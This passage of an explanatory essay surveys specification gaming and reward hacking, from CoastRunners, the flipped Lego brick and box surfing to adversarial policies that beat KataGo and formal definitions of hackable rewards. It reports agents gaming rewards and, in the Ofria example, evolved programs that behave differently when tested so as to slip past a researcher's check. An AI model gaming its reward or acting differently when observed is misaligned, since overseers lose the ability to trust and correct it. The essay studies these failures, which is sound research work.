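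The best-known case from reinforcement learning is an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players understand that they should finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used these points as the reward because they assumed that a high score meant a good race. This assumption worked well enough for people, who wanted to finish anyway. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

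A small error in a reward had a similar effect on a simulated robot arm at DeepMind. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues tried to train the arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The team therefore added smaller rewards for progress. In the main version, reaching the brick earned 0.125, lifting it at least 3 centimetres above the table earned 0.25, and stacking it earned 1. They reasoned that the brick could be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm was holding it.

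While a team was designing rewards to train a simulated arm to stack bricks, one agent earned the grasping reward by flipping a brick over. The team had calculated that reward from the wrong reference point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top once the brick is upside down. Retellings often leave out that this was a failed draft. With corrected rewards and varied starting positions, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

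Correcting the reference point didn't remove every problem with rewards for progress. Another agent held on to its brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues avoided these loopholes by starting some practice attempts partway through a successful movement, for example with the brick already in the gripper. The agent could then reach the goal by chance and learn from a reward for the finished stack alone.

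The main cases differ in their training method as well as in what went wrong:

| Case | Training | Opponent that also learned? | What the agent exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Evolution | No | Errors from time steps |
| Vibrating soft robots | Evolution | No | Errors in ground contact |
| Endless points in Q\*bert | Evolution | No | A bug in the game |
| Tall creatures that fall | Evolution | No | A poor measure of walking |
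| Circling boat | Reinforcement learning | No | Points that didn't require finishing |
| Flipped Lego brick | Reinforcement learning | No | The wrong reference point in the reward |
| Box surfing | Reinforcement learning | Yes | A push with no counterforce |

### Does competition encourage exploits or expose them?

Most of these agents had no opponent that learned, so competition isn't necessary for exploits, but it can make them more likely. Surfing became worthwhile only after the hiders' forts and locked ramps had closed the easier routes. A seeker under that pressure benefits from any route that still works, including one the designers didn't intend.

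The hiders limited surfing by locking the boxes that the seekers needed for it. The flaw stayed in the simulator, however, and smaller teams often couldn't lock every box in time. Opponents can hold back an exploit only if it reduces their reward and the rules let them block it. The boat in CoastRunners had rivals, but they lost nothing when it circled, and they weren't learning.

A defence can be an exploit too. The hiders kept ramps from the seekers by locking them in place, but also by shoving them through walls. Competition rewards whatever defeats the other side, so agents learn a fair defence over an unfair one only if the fair one works better or is easier to learn.

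A program can also win through flaws in its opponents' code. In 1997, students on an AI course at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, a network trained by evolution, won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that point, ran out of memory and crashed. These opponents were fixed programs, so they couldn't adapt as the hiders had.

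Sometimes the opponent is the researcher, and programs evolve ways around the researcher's controls. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population eventually sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs like those of the normal environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so many passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each family line and removing the faster programs as they ran.

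The hide-and-seek experiments don't show how much competition adds to the risk that agents will exploit flaws, because Baker and colleagues didn't count exploits in their experiments without opponents. They measured how far agents and boxes moved. A fair test would train agents with and without learning opponents in the same flawed simulation for the same number of steps, then count the flaws each group exploited.

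### From simulation to real robots

A strategy that depends on free energy in a simulator fails on a real machine. Popov and colleagues reported in 2017 that, in their first experiments, performance and learning speed in the simulator generally matched those on the physical arm. This is encouraging for ordinary movements but less reassuring about exploits, because an agent may find the few situations in which a generally accurate simulator is wrong.

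Robotics researchers often vary the friction, weights and delays in a simulator between episodes, so that a strategy that relies on one exact value stops working during training. But this can't remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. If the simulator lets an agent propel itself without pushing against anything, for example, the agent can surf on both light and heavy boxes, provided the force is strong enough.

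Another approach is to test simulated behaviors on the real robot before settling on one. Antoine Cully and colleagues used simulated evolution to prepare a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot. When the robot was damaged, it tried promising gaits on the real floor and in under two minutes found one that worked. A gait that succeeded only because of a simulator error would fail its trial, and the robot could try another. The team had thought it impossible to walk without any foot touching the ground, but the collection included a gait in which the simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

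Training on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but it can produce a strategy that works only on one device. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signals apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. The circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When he switched off parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because they had been influencing it electromagnetically. Thompson had tested every candidate on the same chip in the same room, so selection didn't favour circuits that would also work elsewhere.

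Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are one instance of a wider problem, in which designers make a false assumption about the world and an agent exploits it. In their example, the designers of a system that directs traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes, and a sufficiently capable agent could find one. Outside a simulator, no single programmer can correct the environment and restart training.

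## Do self-play strategies hold up against unfamiliar opponents?

An agent that beats all its earlier copies plays better in general only if strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is *non-transitive*, because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program starts by always playing rock, and each round of naive self-play trains it to beat only its latest version. A win scores 1 and a loss −1.

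| Round | Opponent in training | What the program learns | Score against that opponent | Score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | +1 | 0 |

The program beats its predecessor in every game of every round, so it appears to improve steadily, but after three rounds it is back where it started. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* paper (2019) describes this as an agent "chasing its tail". Training against an equal mixture of all past versions, called *fictitious self-play*, avoids this cycle. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But the proof assumes that the agent finds the best reply in each round, which no program can do in Go.

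The *exploitability* of a policy π measures how far it falls short of such play:

exploitability(π) = the best average score any opponent can get against π − the score that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing each move at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program, because nobody knows its best possible opponent. But if an opponent reliably beats the program, the program's exploitability is at least as high as that opponent's average score against it.

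### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo had already won the match when it played Lee in the fourth game on 13 March 2016. It was ahead in that game too until move 78, when Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones in the centre. AlphaGo's policy network gave that move a one in ten thousand chance of being played, the same as move 37.

AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was still about 70% after move 79 and collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that commentators considered plainly bad, and it resigned after move 180. It probably played them because it chose moves to maximise its estimated chance of winning. When every sensible move seems to lose, a move that works only if the opponent misses an obvious reply may score as well as any other.

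DeepMind attributed the upset to the low probability AlphaGo had assigned to Lee's move. AlphaGo's search used the same priors for Lee's moves as for its own, so it spent very few simulations on this reply. This explains why AlphaGo allowed the move, but it doesn't fully explain the mistake at move 79, when the stone was already on the board and AlphaGo had a whole turn to study it. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high for another eight moves, which suggests that it also misjudged the resulting positions.

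If the mistake came at move 79, as Hassabis wrote, a better reply would have kept AlphaGo ahead. Lee's move would then have been a brilliant practical choice that worked against this opponent but didn't force a win. Either way, a single lost game can't show whether a program has a systematic weakness. Researchers have since trained opponents to find such weaknesses.

### Opponents that hardly play

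An *adversarial policy* is trained to beat one particular agent by finding its weaknesses, not to play well in general. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained several for simulated sports between two robots, most of them human-shaped. The victims were agents that another team had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim's policy fixed, so it was part of the adversary's environment. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim, and received a reward only for winning.

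In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground, never standing up, and won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. An adversarial goalkeeper in a penalty shootout never stood up either. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three wrestlers it faced fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, it won only 62% and 45% of games, which was worse than ordinary opponents did.

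The researchers then hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. As expected, the runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games instead of 47%. But against the adversary, it won 99%. The adversary had therefore been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way. A blocker that did nothing won less than 1% of games, so lying down was not enough and the particular posture mattered.

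Further training against the adversary protected the runner from it, but the researchers then trained a new adversary that won by physically interfering with the runner. These robots were clumsy by human standards, which may be why they were easy to fool. Researchers could test this explanation in Go, where the best programs were already far stronger than any person.

### A blind spot in KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. As with the robots, they trained an adversary against a fixed victim. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. The adversary started from random parameters and learned only from its own turns. Its modified tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play uses its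 own network to predict its opponent's moves.

The team started with an early, weaker version of KataGo so that the adversary had a chance of winning some games. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the team moved on, first to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

The researchers' first adversary relied on a scoring technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, stones left on the board count even if any human player would agree they are lost. The adversary scattered hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed and won the count. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo ran eight simulations a move. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule against early passing and trained again.

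The second adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play. It built a small group of stones and let KataGo surround the group with a large ring of stones. It then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo less vulnerable, but the adversary still won most games. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move, though only 50 games were played at that setting. Each move then takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. If the adversary plays each colour equally often, perfect play by both sides would average a score of 0, so a 97.3% win rate puts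 KataGo's exploitability at about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1.

The adversary was otherwise poor at Go. It beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to human amateurs, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. That may be true among players who are all trying to play well, but not for an opponent trained to find one program's weaknesses.

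Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but a person can use its method without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other players used the same method to beat several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary had therefore found an idea that people could understand and that worked on programs it had never played.

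Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. Players who want to win or to study good moves have little reason to build a group that looks doomed inside an enemy ring. KataGo had no incentive to build one in self-play either, because it evaluated such rings as safe.

### Can more training remove the blind spot?

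KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, a new network running only 32 simulations a move won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network running 4,096 simulations a move.

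Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the repair to KataGo, in its later versions. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo.

The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network might have learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, one that fails for very large groups. A *transformer* can relate distant points on the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level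 of top human players when it searched enough.

All three lost to newly trained adversaries:

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
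| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same work. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones. Its play relied on recapturing one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented this, and a group it had counted as captured survived. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so the program had the information it needed.

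The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained adversary made almost no headway once the program searched more. People also find the repaired KataGo harder to trick. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game that Pelrine won against the December 2023 network, which was limited to a single simulation a move. According to the site, the method needs more precision against deeper search and is hard for people to learn.

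Still, a person can easily see that the different rings are variations on one idea. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had met but misjudged rings of a different size or with different stones inside. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, though they can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. An opponent with the same strength and reasoning doesn't encourage a program to explore, and both players may settle on the same mistaken test for whether a group is safe.

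The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests can't show whether the 2026 version still has the weakness. A proper test would require training a new adversary against that version, because a program that beats the old adversaries may only have learned to counter the particular rings they build.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had earlier tried to make the search for weaknesses part of training for the video game StarCraft II. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Unit types counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors, which makes cycles a serious problem.

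Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar, a program that trained in a league of agents with different purposes. Three *main agents*, one for each race in the game, tried to beat everyone. Three *main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents and had no need to do well against anyone else. Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. The team regularly saved frozen copies of these agents as further opponents, and almost 900 players had joined the league after 44 days.

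The main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and half against past players of all kinds. They kept the remaining 15% for old opponents they could no longer beat and for successful exploiters. Among past players, the training favoured those that gave the most trouble:

probability of choosing opponent B ∝ (1 − chance of beating B)^p

Here p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose a main agent beats three past players in 95%, 80% and 30% of games. With p = 2, it would meet them in about 0.5%, 7.5% and 92% of these games. If it chose opponents evenly, it would play two thirds of its games against those it already usually beats, and a rare strategy that reliably defeats it could have little effect on its average results.

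A main exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. Training then reset it to a policy learned from human games, so that it would look for a new strategy. The exploiters' strategies didn't have to be sound, because even a reckless early attack is useful in training if the main agent learns to defend against it.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the highest league for human players, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server. Main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents improved against test opponents that had never been in the league. This is decent evidence that the league made them harder to exploit. Human games also contributed a great deal, since all the agents started by imitating people, and a policy that only imitated them already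 ranked above 84% of players.

The online games were a poor test of whether a determined opponent could find a weakness. AlphaStar played anonymously against changing opponents, so nobody could study it and come back with a plan, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure its resistance to repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes praising AlphaStar, said he could still spot some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports exploiters that were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses, so the original league may have missed some.

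A league also exposes only the weaknesses that its exploiters can find in the time they have. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of adversarial training in Go, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won the series 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, meaning he played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The series marked ten years since Lee's match with AlphaGo, which was played without a handicap.

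Two stones are worth about 18 points, and programs estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99% from the start. He had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
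| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* describes how Shin lost his whole advantage in the first game after a mistake in the lower right corner. For the second, he had prepared a different approach. He steered the opening into a corner sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, and he played it without error. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that this left KataGo less room to create complications. Professionals know many such sequences from studying programs, so Shin was partly using what people had learned from self-play. In the third game he concentrated on territory and avoided complicated fights, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

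Reports of the games describe nothing like the ring attack. Shin won by protecting a lead, so the series doesn't show whether KataGo still misjudges rings. It also doesn't show that he plays as well as KataGo. If he began each game about 18.5 points ahead, as the programs estimated, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. Shin said before the series that nobody could currently beat such a program on even terms, and afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning regularly with two stones.

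The result is still better than many experts had expected, as some analysts thought a human player might need six stones. Shin remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. This could be another effect of self-play, though three games are too few to test that idea. A risky move works only if the opponent makes a mistake, and a program trained against copies of itself may underestimate how often a tired human will make one.

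### Can a player with blind spots be competent?

A strategy can be good even if the program that found it fails elsewhere, so KataGo's losses to amateurish opponents don't by themselves discredit the moves that self-play programs discover. AlphaGo played move 37 early in the game, when the board held no large rings, and its mishandling of move 78 two games later doesn't make move 37 any worse. Blind spots matter more when a program's evaluation is the main evidence for a strategy. KataGo's favorable evaluation of move 37 is strong evidence because KataGo has proved reliable in ordinary openings. Its evaluation of a position with a large ring of stones would be weak evidence, even at 99% confidence. AlphaZero's sacrifices have a different kind of support, because they worked against Stockfish, whose evaluations did not come from the same self-play.

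People have blind spots too. Professionals dismissed the early 3-3 invasion for generations, and most of those watching move 37 thought it was a mistake. In these experiments, the adversary could play an enormous number of games against a version of KataGo that never learned from its losses, which no top professional has had to face. Someone who could do the same with a frozen copy of Shin Jinseo might well find embarrassing weaknesses in him.

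This reply is fair but incomplete, because the two kinds of blind spot differ in how easily the player can correct them. The humans erred on hard questions of judgment that took superhuman programs to settle. KataGo misjudged whether a group of stones was about to be captured, and Tseng and colleagues note that even novices can easily learn to defend against the attack. A person who lost a ring this way would probably watch for rings of every shape from then on, whereas KataGo trained on many examples and still fell for a slightly different one.

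KataGo's skill is therefore real but uneven, and its strength in ordinary games is a poor guide to where it will fail. One of its surprising strategies can reasonably be called competent if it has held up against strong opponents who were free to look for a refutation, in the kind of position where KataGo would use it, but not if it has only beaten copies of KataGo.

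## What separates a creative strategy from an exploit?

A strategy can hold up against strong new opponents and still depend on a flaw. Hiders without enough time to lock every box are exposed to a surfing seeker however well they play, because the simulator lets seekers ride on boxes. The reward doesn't distinguish strategies that depend on a flaw from those that don't, either. If the seekers keep a hider in view for 100 of the 144 scored steps in a game, their return is 100 − 44 = 56 whether they climbed a ramp or surfed.

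Telling a creative strategy from an exploit therefore requires a standard from outside the reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds one into a set of small test worlds. Each world gives the agent a reward and also has a hidden *performance function*, which measures whether the agent behaved as intended. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) similarly puts a known gap between reward and intention into its environment, so that a remedy's effect on the gap can be measured exactly. It points out that researchers have found most other cases only after training or deployment. Both designs work because their makers knew in advance what they wanted to rule out, whereas nobody at OpenAI knew to rule out box surfing.

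### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student who copies another's homework, getting the right answers that the teacher rewards without learning the material. They use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so a bug in a simulator also counts as a mistake in the specification. An agent's ingenuity is a welcome surprise when the specification is right, as with move 37, but when it is wrong, the agent may flip a Lego brick instead of stacking it. They put the two kinds of solution on a spectrum and say they have no "objective way to distinguish between them".

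Their post also explains why researchers react so differently to the same behaviour. Someone using a video game to test whether a learning algorithm can find high rewards will see a clever loophole as a good sign, but a loophole is a problem for someone who wants bricks stacked, because the agent can earn the reward without stacking them.

*Reward hacking* is often another name for specification gaming, and Dharna and colleagues use it that way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns to do during training and studies specification gaming in models already in use. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online post, observes that on one common definition the term describes a trained model together with the reward it was trained on and an assumed "true" reward. Without that "true" reward, nobody can say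 that the model has done anything wrong.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. The reward that the agent trains on is a *proxy*, a stand-in for the *true reward*, which would score exactly what the designer cares about. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its average return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

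J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, changing from π to π′ raises the score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally important to the owner. If the owner rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never score higher by cleaning fewer rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning just the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

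Even the safer of these rewards stops being safe if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and cleans nothing else averages 0.5 under both the reward for attic and bedroom and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen averages 0 under the first reward and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score.

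Almost any reward a designer could write is hackable by this definition, so the definition alone can't separate good strategies from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict". A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because some imaginable policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but training on dishes will never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

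Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to ordinary usage. They argue that designers usually write a reward with some range of behaviour in mind, which they call the *base policy*. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys so long as cars drive roughly as people drive. Hacking has occurred if training on such a proxy ends with

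J₂(policy trained on the proxy) < J₂(base policy)

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies for the true reward. An agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward will do terribly, but it hasn't hacked a proxy. The inequality also excludes mediocre results that still improve on the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

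CoastRunners fits well. If the base policy is ordinary human play, hitting targets and completing the course are probably correlated. The trained boat scored more points than human players but never finished the race, so it did worse than the base policy at what the designers wanted.

Box surfing fits less well, because both definitions compare two rewards within one environment, and the flaw in hide-and-seek was in the physics rather than the reward. The same inequality is still useful if J₁ is a strategy's score in the simulator and J₂ is the score it would get in the world the simulator represents. Switching from ramp use to surfing may raise J₁, but it lowers J₂, since a real seeker standing on a box couldn't make it move.

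Dharna and colleagues similarly distinguish flawed rewards, which designers fix by changing the reward, from environments with too few constraints, which they fix by changing the environment. They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. The boat is the standard example of a bad reward, but its circling also depended on a lagoon and targets that reappear. With a different layout, the same reward would probably not have encouraged circling.

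### Intention, transfer, experts and opponents

The formal definitions of an exploit apply once someone has specified the true outcome. In practice, people use rougher tests, and the most natural is whether the designers intended the strategy. This test correctly classifies the flipped brick as an exploit, since the team plainly wanted a stack. Taken literally, it also classifies move 37 as an exploit, since nobody at DeepMind had that move in mind.

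The test works better if it concerns the designers' goals. DeepMind intended AlphaGo to win within the rules, and move 37 was a way of doing that. A commenter on Krakovna and colleagues' post wrote that designers don't want to tell the agent how to do a task, but still want it done correctly. But designers sometimes care about the means too. OpenAI set up its food-protection game so that the hiders would build large forts, but they protected the food by walling in the seekers.

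Intentions are also hard to determine afterwards. Baker and colleagues present surfing as one of six stages of emergent strategy, but their closing discussion lists it with the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. Baker told Quanta Magazine that surfing was exciting when it happened. These attitudes are compatible, but they don't clearly show what the team intended.

Another test is whether the strategy works on the real task. It settles the case of the evolved robots that vibrated across the floor by using errors in simulated ground contact, because a real floor has no such errors. The test fails when the flaw is in the goal. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The circuit ran on real hardware, so its strategy did not depend on a simulator error. In another experiment,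 people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. A real hand could fool a real observer in the same way. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

A good strategy may also fail to transfer because of a minor difference, such as a motor that responds more slowly than the simulated one. The quality of a strategy is also separate from the agent's skill. Hide-and-seek agents learned shelter construction no faster than untrained networks did, but a fort of boxes is still an effective hiding place.

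Expert approval looks like a promising test in poker. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, partly through *overbets*, bets much larger than the money already in the pot. Noam Brown, who led the work, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that people would usually bet between 25 and 100 dollars into a pot of 100, while the program sometimes bet around 10,000. Strong players had dismissed such bets because weak players made them for no reason. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, where players who keep making bad bets lose a lot of money.

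But that approval came afterward. Before that, professionals would probably have called overbets errors, as commentators at first did with move 37. Experts may also admire a strategy and decline to use it. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk, played Germany with fleets instead of armies and left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspects that players like him could improve their average results by copying this. He still doesn't play the full opening, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Expert approval also can't be used to judge the hide-and-seek strategies, because that game has no experts.

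Success against new opponents is good evidence that a strategy is sound. Libratus beat its opponents even though they received, at the end of each day, a log of every hand it had held, including those it would normally have kept hidden. But soundness doesn't determine whether a strategy is an exploit. The German fleets worked because most players of France saw no threat and didn't attack, so the opening may be unsound, but it breaks no rule and uses no bug. Running off the edge of the map is an exploit, but it may make a hider unbeatable, which would make it the soundest strategy in the environment as it stands.

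### Repairing the flaw

A more direct test is to repair the flaw and see whether the strategy still works. Peter Whidden did this, though he didn't call it a test, when he trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, he rewarded it for reaching screens that looked different from those it had already seen. The agent left the first building and then stayed in a part of the starting town with moving water, flowers and passers-by, where the animation kept producing "new" screens. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ. After that, watching the animation no longer earned rewards but exploring still did, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

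For rewards that encourage progress, mathematics offers a repair that is safe in advance. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* cites a result by Ng and colleagues from 1999. A designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus to each move from s to the next state s′:

bonus = γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Whatever potential the designer picks, the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it. With γ = 1, a boat couldn't exploit such a bonus by circling. Let φ be the fraction of the course completed. A lap of the lagoon might take the boat from 0.30 to 0.32 and back to 0.30, so it gains 0.02 and then loses 0.02, for a net bonus of zero. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat gained points from the targets on every lap and never lost them.

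Nobody appears to have published such a test for hide-and-seek, so the following numbers are invented. The repair stops agents from pushing themselves along in mid-air or on top of a loose box, where nothing receives an opposite push.

| Strategy | Success before repair | Success after repair | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp use | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Box surfing | 70% | 5% | 93% |

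Surfing looks like the better strategy before the repair, which is why the reward favours it. The last column divides the fall by the original rate, so for surfing it is 65/70. If each percentage came from 100 games, luck could easily move the ramp figure by ten points, but it couldn't explain a fall of 65. The measure also allows for degrees, as Krakovna and colleagues' spectrum requires. A strategy might lose a third of its success because one part of it used the flaw. Part of surfing doesn't use the flaw, since the seeker climbs a locked ramp to get onto the box, and that would still work.

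The designers would have to decide whether to train the agents further after the repair. If they didn't, ramp use might drop only because the agents were used to a small push in the air as they jumped. If they did, the seekers might learn a legitimate way to ride, with one standing on the box while a teammate on the floor pushes it. Videos of this would look much like surfing, even though it wouldn't rely on the free push.

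The exact repair also matters. A cruder one might let agents push only while they touch the floor. A seeker halfway up a ramp isn't touching the floor, so this rule would end ramp use too, and a careless researcher might conclude that ramp use had been an exploit.

### Who decides what needs repair?

A more serious objection is that the repair test works only if we already know which features belong in the environment and which are mistakes. If the designers "repaired" the arena by removing the ramps, ramp use would fall from 40% to 0%, a larger proportional drop than surfing's. Forts would also fail without boxes, because every strategy depends on something in the environment. If the designers' wishes alone decide which features belong, the repair test is the same as the intention test.

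One reply is that the list comes from the world the simulator represents. Baker and colleagues wanted behaviour that was physically grounded and relevant to people, and OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* describes the arena as a high-fidelity physics simulator. In the physical world, people can climb slopes but can't move themselves along by pushing on nothing. So ramps belong on the list and the free push doesn't, whether or not the team liked surfing.

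This reply works for the ramps but not for the locks. Unlike a real box, a locked box won't move however hard the other team pushes. If the list includes only what real physics allows, it must exclude the locks and therefore many of the forts, even though few people would call fort building an exploit.

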